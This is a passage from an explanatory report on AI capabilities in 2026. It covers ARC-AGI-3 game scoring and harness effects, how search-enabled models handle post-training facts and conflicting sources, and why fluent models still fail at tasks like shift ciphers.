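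In an invented example, a game shows a blue L-shape, a wall with a grey gate, and an L-shaped outline behind the wall. The player tries the keys and finds that four of them move the L. This is exploration, the first of four abilities that the games are meant to test. When the L crosses a yellow tile, the gate opens, so the player concludes that yellow tiles open gates (modelling). Because the outline matches the L, the player guesses that the goal is to fit the L into it (goal-setting). The player then works out a short route over the yellow tile, through the gate and into the outline (planning). The next level might add a second yellow tile that closes the gate again.

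To rule out lucky wins, the designers required that a program acting at random win no more than once in 10,000 attempts on any level beyond the introductory ones. They also checked that games differed from one another by testing whether one program could solve two games and be less than half as long as two separate solutions.

### Counting actions

The score depends on how many levels a model completes and on how many actions it needs compared with people. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the model's number of actions, then

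level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

In an example from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the baseline is 10 actions. A model that takes 10 actions scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Reasoning and tool use don't count as actions, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower a model's score.

Later levels count for more, because each level's weight is its number. Take a model that matches the baseline on the first level of a six-level game, needs twice as many actions on the second, and never finishes the third. Its score for the game is

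(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 1.5/21 ≈ 7%

A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The total is the average over all games.

Official runs rarely reach the 1% case. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the human median on a level. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level solved that slowly would earn less than 4%. But the levels come in sequence, so a model that is too slow to understand the first level loses the points for all of them, even if it would have mastered the rest.

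### What the human baseline means

ARC Prize paid members of the public in San Francisco to play the games. Each person had one attempt at a game they had never seen. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished it.

At launch, the baseline was the second-best result among the ten players, as The Decoder reported. That baseline was so strict that one lucky choice early in a level could decide the score. In April, ARC Prize changed it to the median result among the players who completed the level (the slower of the middle two if the number is even). It also raised the limit on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would not spoil an otherwise excellent game. Together, the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

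Under the new limit, a model can score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 without matching the median player on every level, although ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* defines 100% as matching or beating that player on every level. For example, a model that scores 115% on each of the first five levels of a six-level game needs only 62.5% on the last, which it can get while using 26% more actions than the baseline on that level.

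The claim that people can solve 100% of the games applies to the panel as a whole, not to each person, as it did for ARC-AGI-2. In the Foundation's data for the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played one game finished it, while only 2 of 14 finished another. OpenAI estimated from the same logs that the average tester would score 48%, and the public games are the easier ones.

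The commenter momom2 argued that the headline contrast, 100% for people and under 1% for AI, resulted from how ARC Prize built the metric. This is a fair criticism of the 100%, since a typical person would not score that high. But the metric does not account for the whole gap in March, because 48% is still far more than any model scored, even allowing for the harder games the models played.

### From under 1% to 100%

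The best score in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper is 0.5%, for Claude Opus 4.6. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%. The table shows scores from the standard harness and the provider adapter. The standard harness gives every model the same plain interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes in its replies. The provider adapter uses the developer's own features to preserve a model's reasoning between moves. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the later ones from ARC Prize's results table and Faisal.

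| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not given |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not given |
| Summer | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 70.3% | 100.0% |

Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7% is presumably an adapter score, since Faisal gives 81.2% for the standard harness.

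Other recent models scored far lower. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 2.6% on the games, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%. Both had scored around 80% on ARC-AGI-2, which tests whether a model can find a rule in ready-made examples. The scales are not comparable, because only the games penalise extra actions, but being good at finding such rules is evidently not enough to do well on the games.

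ARC Prize credits better logical reasoning for the jump to 30.2%. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before and translated some of them into algebraic notation.

Astra went further in the same direction, with notes that ARC Prize found unusually short and exact. In one game, it wrote a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", meaning three changes, in that order, to the mechanisms with colours 8 and 10. In another, a single line recorded the turn, the player's position, which way it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. Such notes take up far less space than a full frame, which takes 4,096 numbers. They are a plausible reason for Astra's success in the standard harness, where a model depends on its notes. The evidence comes from reading the logs, though, not from an experiment that compared Astra with and without such notes.

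With the provider adapter and the highest reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline includes only people who completed the level, so beating it is harder than beating the typical participant. ARC Prize found that a model that has worked out a game's mechanics usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

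Models still cost far more than people. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for the 55 semi-private games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what the game showed. This is the same propose-and-check loop as in the grid puzzles, except that the player has to use up actions to get each new piece of evidence. The human testers had no such tools and no notepad.

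### Two settings that tripled a score

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. An analysis of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on the ARC-AGI-3 games, published by ARC Prize in May, prompted OpenAI's researchers to examine some of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two problems they found.

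After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning but kept its past moves and the short notes in its replies, so the model had to work out the game again at every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most 42 frames at one character per cell. A game can last hundreds of moves (Astra wrote one of its notes at frame 708), so the frames in which a model first discovered the rules could disappear long before the end.

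OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings that it uses in ChatGPT. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, compaction, replaces an overly long conversation with a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with no change to its weights, and it wrote only about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI reports only the combined effect, so it is unclear how much each setting contributed. The result is not directly comparable with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, although The Decoder presented it as a claim to have beaten that model. Opus 5's score is official, and official scores never include the easier public games.

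ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The table rounds the costs to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
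| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

With the adapter, the effort setting hardly matters. Even with effort set to "none", when there should be little private reasoning to preserve, the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Much of that gain probably came from keeping a better record of the game. Astra might have done worse in the standard harness with low effort than with none because a model that can't reason privately may do its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

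However, memory alone isn't enough to win these games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model search its past actions by running Python code, and designed it around three of the public games. On a variant of another public game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On a different game, the model scored 0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent from May that had memory and tools for running code but scored only 5.2% on the public games.

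### Which score represents the model?

ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it allows a like-for-like comparison. The harness gives the model all the information needed to solve each game and lets it decide what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should succeed under those conditions, and it worries about harnesses that contain human insight into the games. In the Duke experiment, the benefit did not carry over to every unfamiliar game.

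OpenAI replies that no test measures a model in isolation. It trains its models with their earlier reasoning available and preserves that reasoning in its products, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests the models under conditions users rarely encounter. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

The Duke result is a good argument against harnesses designed for these games, but not against the adapter, which preserves any long conversation in the same way. Giving every model the same interface also affects some models more than others. Claude Fable 5.2 scores about 17 points lower with the standard harness than with the adapter, GPT-6.2 about 30 points lower and Gemini 4 Argon about 48 points lower. Switching from the standard harness to the adapter moves GPT-6.2 ahead of Fable 5.2 into first place.

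The adapter score seems better for comparing models with people, since the human players remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The standard score measures how well a model works when it keeps only its own notes, which is a narrower skill. That skill matters when a job is too long for the model's context or when one model has to hand the job over to another.

As with the grid puzzles, neither harness can show how much a model practised beforehand. The designers tried to make practice less useful by giving the private games few mechanics in common with the public ones. Practice on games in general could still account for part of the rise between March and November.

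### Learning while the weights stay fixed

A model that gets better at a game as it plays usually learns from its prompt, as it does with few-shot examples, and its weights don't change. The harness adds each new frame, action and note to the prompt. In the invented game, once the prompt contains the note "yellow opens gate", the model is more likely to move towards the yellow tile. If someone deletes the conversation and the notes, the model has to rediscover what the yellow tile does.

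Frieder's December 2026 paper, which also covers the ARC-AGI-2 system, describes an agent that relies on this kind of learning. The agent tests an idea about the rules with a short batch of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files. These files are still available when its context fills up and a new one starts. Saving the rejected ideas keeps the agent from testing the same wrong idea twice.

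The system scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours. Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

Frieder did not train any weights on the test games, but one of the selected entries loaded a second set of weights after six hours of play, which had been trained with reinforcement learning before the test. So earlier training can improve how well a model explores and takes notes, even though what it learns about a particular game exists only in its context and files.

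Other systems do update their weights from game to game. One from May, listed on the community leaderboard, kept its updates across levels and games and scored 63.1% on the public set. That was far above the official scores at the time, but the public games are easier, and it is unclear how much of the score came from the weight updates rather than the rest of the system.

### What the games leave out

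ARC Prize acknowledges that the games are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect. This makes learning much easier, because a player who sees a lever open a gate once knows what it does in that state. Outside such games, one lever might work 80% of the time and another 60%. A player would need to pull each about 80 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Testing which of two advertisements sells more shoes is a problem of this kind.

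Every game also has a definite goal that at least two people have reached, and moves have no time limit. Many real jobs have deadlines and no agreed endpoint. Faisal reports that the Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

The games are also a poor test of how models cope when something they have learned stops being true. A later level can add a complication, such as the second yellow tile, but each game's rules stay the same, so a carefully confirmed note usually remains correct until the end.

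## Can models use facts that are newer than their training?

Facts about the world go out of date. In 2023, Chang and colleagues listed real-time information among the weaknesses of language models. Most assistants can now search the web, so they no longer depend only on what they learned in training. They still have to find the right page and recognise it as the right one.

### Why a model's knowledge has a date

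Training sets a model's weights, and the vast majority of providers do not change them after release, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists cutoffs of August 2025 for GPT-5.4 and January 2025 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

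The stated date can be misleading for a particular source. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, define a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that the model fits best. To find it, they collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and computed each model's perplexity on every version:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ ln P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)]

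Here N is the number of tokens in the text. A model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a lower value means the model predicts the text better. The month with the lowest perplexity is the effective cutoff.

The training data of RedPajama, an open model, included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model's effective cutoff was in mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in its training data came from before 2023. Most of this old text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, because even a recent crawl picks up many old copies of articles. The software developers use to remove duplicates missed copies that differed in small details such as spacing.

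Repetition can also help developers by making a model's effective cutoff later. The Pythia models were trained on three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and their perplexity was lowest for that month. A version of Pythia trained without the duplicates had an earlier effective cutoff. A model's knowledge of a subject therefore depends on how often each version appeared in training, as well as how recent the newest version was.

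This may be why models sometimes give an old answer even though they have seen the new one. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a test based on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, cites an earlier benchmark on which models often picked the current answer from a list but wrote an outdated one when given no options.

A model can also know about events that happened after its stated cutoff, sometimes a few months after, and it may not have a single cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) looked for dates at which models' knowledge of news events dropped, and found one or two for most models and three for Mixtral-8x22B. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99% of questions about later events, while the small Gemma 3 4B declined only 13%, so some models are much more likely than others to make something up.

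### The first tests

*RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) tested models on about 30 questions a week from news quizzes by CNN, USA Today and The Week. Over the first year, GPT-3 gave exactly the right answer to 15.3% of them from memory and 34.6% when the prompt included news articles found with Google. Passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia did not help (13.3%). On a multiple-choice version, GPT-3 got 66.5% right with Google, while the researchers, also using Google, got 96.7% of a sample right.

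*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduces FreshQA, a set of 600 questions of four types. Some answers never change, such as the breed of dog that Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping. Others change over several years (how many models Tesla offers) or within a year (Brad Pitt's latest film). Questions of the fourth type have false premises. An example is which round Novak Djokovic lost in at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed to play.

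For each question, a program ran one Google search and put the dated results in GPT-4's prompt, newest last. The table shows the share of answers in which every statement was correct and up to date.

| Type of question | GPT-4 from memory | GPT-4 with search results |
|---|---|---|
| Answer never changes | 64.3% | 94.4% |
| Answer changes over years | 4.0% | 77.6% |
| Answer changes within a year | 12.0% | 59.2% |
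| False premise | 33.9% | 71.0% |
| All | 28.6% | 75.6% |

The strict marking makes GPT-4's memory look worse than it was. It gave no credit for a correct answer that included an outdated detail, and usually none when GPT-4 warned that its information might be old. When Vu and colleagues marked only the main answer, GPT-4 scored 46.4% from memory and 77.8% with search, a gain of 31 points compared with 47 under strict marking.

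### Scores in 2026

Newer models have learned many of FreshQA's answers. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.3% on a recent version of FreshQA without internet access, about the same as GPT-4 scored with search in 2023. FreshQA updates its answers but keeps the same questions, and many of the answers change slowly enough that new training data can include the current ones.

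LiveNewsBench avoids this by replacing its questions every few months. A model writes the questions from groups of news articles about the same event, and each question needs information from more than one article. The table shows results on 200 human-checked questions about events in November and December 2025. The tested models could run up to five searches and open up to five pages.

| Model | From memory | With search |
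|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.5% | 49.5% |

Even the scores that models got from memory include some correct guesses. When asked which US agency had struck a dock in Venezuela, several models named the CIA, probably because of its history of covert operations.

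The harness affects scores here as much as it did in the games. GPT-5.2 scored 90% with OpenAI's search service, 16 points higher than in the table, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 40% with Anthropic's search service. The two services had no common limit on searches, so the scores don't compare the companies fairly.

LiveNewsBench excludes questions whose answers may change again. Hu and colleagues tested this harder case with 144 questions about fast-changing facts, taken from three existing collections. GPT-5.4 got 48.6% right from memory and 70.1% with search, the best result of the 13 models in their main comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 34.0% to 64.6%, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 26.4% to 49.3%. These models date from early 2026, and models available in December may do better.

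Search can also lower a model's score. GPT-5.4 scored lower with DuckDuckGo (36.1%) and with Tavily, a search service built for AI systems (41.0%), than it did from memory. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B improved with every search engine, from 16.7% to between 32% and 47%. Poor search results can lower a score more when the model already answers many questions correctly from memory.

Small models have particular trouble with recent facts. In *LiveSearchBench* (2025), two models with 3 billion weights averaged 28.8% on facts that were new in late 2021 and 12.2% on facts that were new in mid-2025, across several methods that included search.

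### Where a search goes wrong

Suppose someone asks in December 2026 whether the town library is open on Saturdays (an invented example). An assistant goes through several steps, and each can fail:

1. It decides whether to search. If it doesn't, it may give the opening hours it learned in training.
2. It writes a query. If it adds "2025" because it has the wrong idea of today's date, it will find last year's timetable.
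3. It chooses which results to open. The first one may be about a library in another town with the same name.
4. It compares what it has found. An old timetable lists Saturday hours, but a report from November describes the library's closure.
5. It reads the chosen page and answers. It may misread the timetable, or fall back on what it remembers.

The first step is deciding whether to search, and models sometimes search unnecessarily or fail to search when they should. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) cites studies in which models searched more than they needed to, and another in which a model's judgment about whether it needed a tool did not match whether it used one. Some models try to search but write the command in the wrong format. In LiveNewsBench, Kimi K2 Thinking made this mistake with search or browsing commands in 44% of samples, compared with 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

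The harness can help with the second step by including today's date in the prompt, because the model can't otherwise determine it. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) uses a prompt that contains the current time and instructions to turn words like "yesterday" into calendar dates before searching. The prompt also includes instructions to check when each page was published and, if sources conflict, to prefer the most recent credible one.

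In 2022, the main problem was finding the right page. Kasai and colleagues reviewed six weeks of GPT-3's answers and found that 34% were wrong because the search missed the necessary information, and 13% because GPT-3 misread it.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite for newer models. For each wrong answer, their program first checked whether the model had found the information it needed. It then gave the model only the right pages. If the model still failed, it had misread them. If it succeeded, the program added the other pages back, and if the model then failed, those pages had distracted it. For GPT-5.4, 88.9% of the reviewed failures involved reading or distraction and 27.8% involved the query or the search, with some involving both. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Distraction was more common than misreading.

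Part of this reversal may come from the questions. The largest group, 64 of the 144, is from SealQA, whose makers revised each question until leading models consistently failed. The reviewed failures are also few. The percentages and significance tests are consistent with 18 for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini, although the models gave 43 and 51 wrong answers. The other 25 errors for each model were presumably left out because about 25 answers in the key were wrong. The team set such cases aside and found that most of these key answers had once been right but were now out of date. Without those questions, GPT-5.4's score would be about 85% instead of 70%.

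### Newer isn't always better

Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini fixed sets of documents to see which types of pages distract models. Each set had about the same number of distracting pages, and only their type changed.

| Pages in the prompt besides the right ones | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Outdated pages and pages that answer a slightly different question | 55.6% |
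| The same, plus old pages with new dates and pages with invented facts | 43.1% |
| The same, with the web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

Outdated pages alone did little harm, because a model can usually get the right answer by choosing the newest page. This fails when the newest page is about a different question. For example, one question was about the record for Album of the Year wins. A 2026 page correctly named Taylor Swift as the artist with the most wins, but the overall record, which includes sound engineers, was higher. In the library example, a newer page about another town's library would cause the same kind of mistake.

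The fall from 43.1% to 34.0% suggests that the model judges pages partly by where they come from. This is often sensible, and it was easy here because the invented pages had suspicious addresses. But when the team swapped the addresses of right and wrong pages without changing their content, accuracy fell by 23.6 percentage points.

One remedy was to have a model judge each page's relevance and reliability before answering. On the set with invented facts and visible addresses, this raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 43.1% to 57.6%. With outdated pages alone, the score fell from 64.6% to 62.5%. The model can evidently judge pages better than it does when it answers directly, but it still scored lower than when given only the right pages.

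### When a page contradicts the model's memory

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between two documents, as in the experiment above, from conflicts between a document and what a model learned in training. (A model's own knowledge can also be inconsistent, so that it answers differently when a question is reworded.)

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tests how models answer when a document contradicts their memory. It has 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and dates. Each model answered first from memory, then with a document that contained either the right answer or an altered one.

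| Model | Used a wrong document when its memory was right | Kept a wrong memory when the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus (2024) | 31.3% | 4.2% |

So these models rarely ignored a correct document, but they often accepted a false one. They were less likely to accept a false claim the further it was from the truth. For example, GPT-4o answered without a document that Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a US House committee in 1975, one year too early. It switched to 1965 when a document gave that year, but kept its own answer when the document gave 1899. Models were also more likely to keep an answer if they had given it a high probability.

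Newer models gave similar results in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), which put a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models first gave their own answer and were then shown the sentence as a new source, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. The models followed the false sentence less often when the fact was about something well known.

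These higher rates don't mean that models have become more likely to accept false statements since 2024. Many of the questions were about obscure films and books, so a model often had no firm knowledge that contradicted the sentence, and nothing in the prompt suggested that the sentence might be false. Telling the models to use their own knowledge cut the rate to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model.

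Search may not correct a model's answer when a fact has changed, which is when people most need to search. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), based on a keynote talk, reports that documents were least likely to change a model's answer about facts that change over time or are in dispute. Kasai and colleagues saw a related problem in GPT-3, which tended to give an outdated answer when the articles it received did not contain the current one.

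### How accurate are assistants about the news?

The largest study of AI assistants' answers about current affairs is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC and other public broadcasters. It involved 22 organisations from 18 countries and covered 14 languages. Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* reports that professional journalists rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

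AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports at least one significant problem in 45% of the assistants' answers about the news. That figure includes sourcing problems as well as factual errors. Sourcing problems were the most common, with missing, misleading or wrong attributions in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of its sourcing.

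The raters worked for broadcasters, who have reason to be strict about how others use their reporting, and there is no comparable figure for news written by people. But an assistant that makes a major factual error in one in five answers is a poor substitute for a newspaper. The results were somewhat better than those of an earlier BBC study. The study tested 2025 products, and the assistants of late 2026 run on much better models.

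### Changing what the model knows

Searching makes every answer more expensive and leaves the model itself out of date. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, it raised token costs per question from about 4 cents to 8 cents for GPT-5.4, and from 3 cents to 49 cents for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers could instead update the model.

Fact editing adjusts some of a model's weights until it gives a new answer to a particular question. However, the model may not update its answers about other facts that depend on the one that changed. For example, an edited model might correctly name a company's new chief executive, but when asked where the chief executive went to university, it may still answer for the old one. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) cites two studies, from 2023 and 2024, in which models often failed to apply edited facts to questions that take several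 steps.

Continued training feeds the model new text, so it can update many facts at once. *Carpe Diem* (2023) warns of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses older knowledge as it learns new facts, and points out that some tests miss this because they ask only about new and updated facts. Ideally, training would remove outdated knowledge and keep everything else. Removing outdated knowledge may be difficult, though the evidence from RedPajama comes from training from scratch rather than continued training. One recent copy of Wikipedia in its training data had little effect against many older ones.

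A third method is to store new facts in files for later tasks, as Frieder's agent did with the rules of its games. The harness has to find the right record and put it in the prompt, and the model has to act on it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) stresses that a record in the prompt may have no effect on what the agent does. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the latest value of a fact was in the prompt in 55 difficult cases, and the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

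Stored records also go out of date. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changed which commands worked while agents were using them. Qwen 3.6 27B tried 3.67 outdated commands per task without stored memory and 2.05 with it. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried more with memory (2.76) than without (2.38), perhaps because it kept looking up old notes.

Adding newer records isn't enough either, since people also ask about the past. In *Recall or Recheck?* (2026), agents answered questions about the changing contents of a phone. Extending their memory up to the time of the question improved answers about the current state but made answers about earlier states worse, because the later records competed with the earlier ones. The overall success rate changed by less than three points.

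Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new experience without losing what it knew, remains unsolved in late 2026. Agents can keep notes from one task to the next but use them unreliably. The weights of most released models still change only when the developer brings out a new version.

### What search has fixed

Search has largely fixed the part of the 2023 weakness that came from missing information. A good model with a good search engine will usually find the answer if the event has happened, the press has covered it and the answer won't change again. GPT-5.2 could not have scored 90% on two-month-old news from memory.

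Facts that keep changing are harder because the web keeps old versions alongside new ones. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with search, and it scored 85.7% on FreshQA questions with fast-changing answers but only 54.7% on SealQA questions, even though its failures rarely came from the search itself. Their questions leave out facts that change by the minute, such as share prices. For those, an assistant needs a live data feed, since a web page may be out of date before the model has read it.

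## Why can a model write well and still fail at tasks that look easier?

A person who can write a clear news report can also reverse a list of words. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote good reports, but its accuracy at reversing word lists fell from 97% when the result was an ordinary sentence to 53% when it was a jumble. Researchers have tried to explain such failures by what models learn to predict, by a difference between knowing a language and using it, and by a gap between producing text and understanding it. The kinds of answers that developers can reward also matter, and help explain which failures have since gone away.

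### A pull towards probable text

The reversal test comes from *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023). The paper predicts that because models learn by predicting internet text, they will make more errors when the right answer is improbable text, even on tasks where probability should not matter.

Their main example is a shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "own" becomes "bja" and "owl" becomes "bjy". Decoding takes no judgment, since each coded message has exactly one solution. Bayes' rule shows how probability can still affect the result:

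P(answer | code) ∝ P(code | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right is how well an answer fits the code, and the second is how likely the answer is as a piece of English. If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, and the second would make no difference. Suppose instead that it has learned the cipher almost perfectly, and gives the code "bjy" a probability of 0.95 if the word is "owl" and 0.01 if it is "own". The sentence so far is "Are they now building a bridge of their", after which "own" has a probability of 0.2 and "owl" 0.0001 (all these probabilities are invented). Then

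own: 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002

owl: 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.000095

The calculation gives odds of 21 to 1 in favor of the wrong word, and GPT-4 made this mistake when given the sentence. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system that predicts text from imperfect knowledge should make errors of this kind, not that models carry out the calculation.

To test the prediction, researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the words to make a third set. When the text was encoded by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the news sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

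How often a task appears online also mattered. GPT-4 decoded 82% of news sentences when each letter was shifted by 1 place in the alphabet and 76% when the shift was 3, but only 2% when it was 2. Shifts of 1 and 3 are common in explanations of ciphers (Julius Caesar used 3), while a shift of 2 is rare. GPT-4 also sorted words into alphabetical order 80% of the time, but into reverse alphabetical order only 32% of the time. Numbers often appear in both orders in text, and GPT-4 scored 82% when sorting them in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reversing the order was not what made the word task hard.

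The study has no human baseline, and people would probably also decode jumbled text less accurately than a sentence, because context helps them catch mistakes. But anyone who can shift letters by 1 and by 3 should also be able to shift them by 2.

The same pull toward probable text helps explain why models write well. Thousands of essays could satisfy a request for one about the library closure, and probable text is usually fluent and on topic. The pull also makes their writing more alike, as with the many metaphors that compare time to a river. A coded message has only one right answer, so the pull makes errors more likely when that answer is improbable.

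Lappin reviews a 2026 comparison that fits this account. People and five models, including Claude 4.5 and GPT-4o, wrote stories for the same sequences of film images. Measured with Qwen3-VL, the human stories had a perplexity of 13.6 and those by other models between 3.1 and 4.3, where a higher number means less predictable text. The human stories were also less predictable when measured with two other models. Language models may be better at predicting each other's prose than human prose, which would exaggerate the difference. The human stories also scored slightly higher on a combined measure of coherence (0.50, against 0.45 for the best models), so rambling doesn't explain why they were less predictable.

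### Does reasoning remove the pull?

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. In the acronym tasks, the model has to form a word from the first or second letters of the words in a list.

| Task | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Shift cipher, most probable sentences | 51% | 92% |
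| Shift cipher, least probable sentences | 13% | 47% |
| Acronym from first letters (common) | 76% | 100% |
| Acronym from second letters (rare) | 3% | 99.9% |

o1-preview did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones, but it still did worse when the correct answer was improbable. Some of the gap between rare and common tasks returned when the tasks were harder. For example, o1-preview was again better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order when every word in the list began with "i". It also used far more reasoning tokens on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, even though it got nearly all of both right, so a user might notice the difference in the token cost but would miss it by looking only at the score.

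McCoy and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model may favour probable text as it writes its intermediate steps, or may favour a line of reasoning because it leads to a plausible-sounding answer.

These results are from 2024, and current models may make few errors on such short ciphers. Letting a model run code removes the problem, because a three-line program decodes "owl" as easily as "own", but running code doesn't make the model's prose less predictable.

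### Knowing a language and using it

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of competence. Formal competence is command of a language's rules and patterns, such as using "are" rather than "is" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". Functional competence is the use of language in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and working out what other people think. The paper argues that learning to predict words is enough to master formal competence but not necessarily functional competence, so a model trained only to predict text should write fluently long before it can reliably do tasks that need functional competence.

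The distinction comes from research on the brain. Scans show a network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, that responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code. People with global aphasia have lost almost all their language, often after a stroke, yet some can still play chess, do sums and reason about cause and effect. Semantic dementia has nearly the opposite effect. Patients can still speak but may no longer know that pumpkins are orange, even when tested with pictures.

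This evidence is a good reason not to infer reasoning ability from fluent prose, but it doesn't show that a system trained on text can't learn to reason. Mahowald and colleagues make the same point, noting that people write down a great deal of their reasoning and knowledge. However, they speculate that models would need, or at least benefit from, separate mechanisms for the two kinds of competence. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms in the adult brain don't show that language and thought develop separately in a child.

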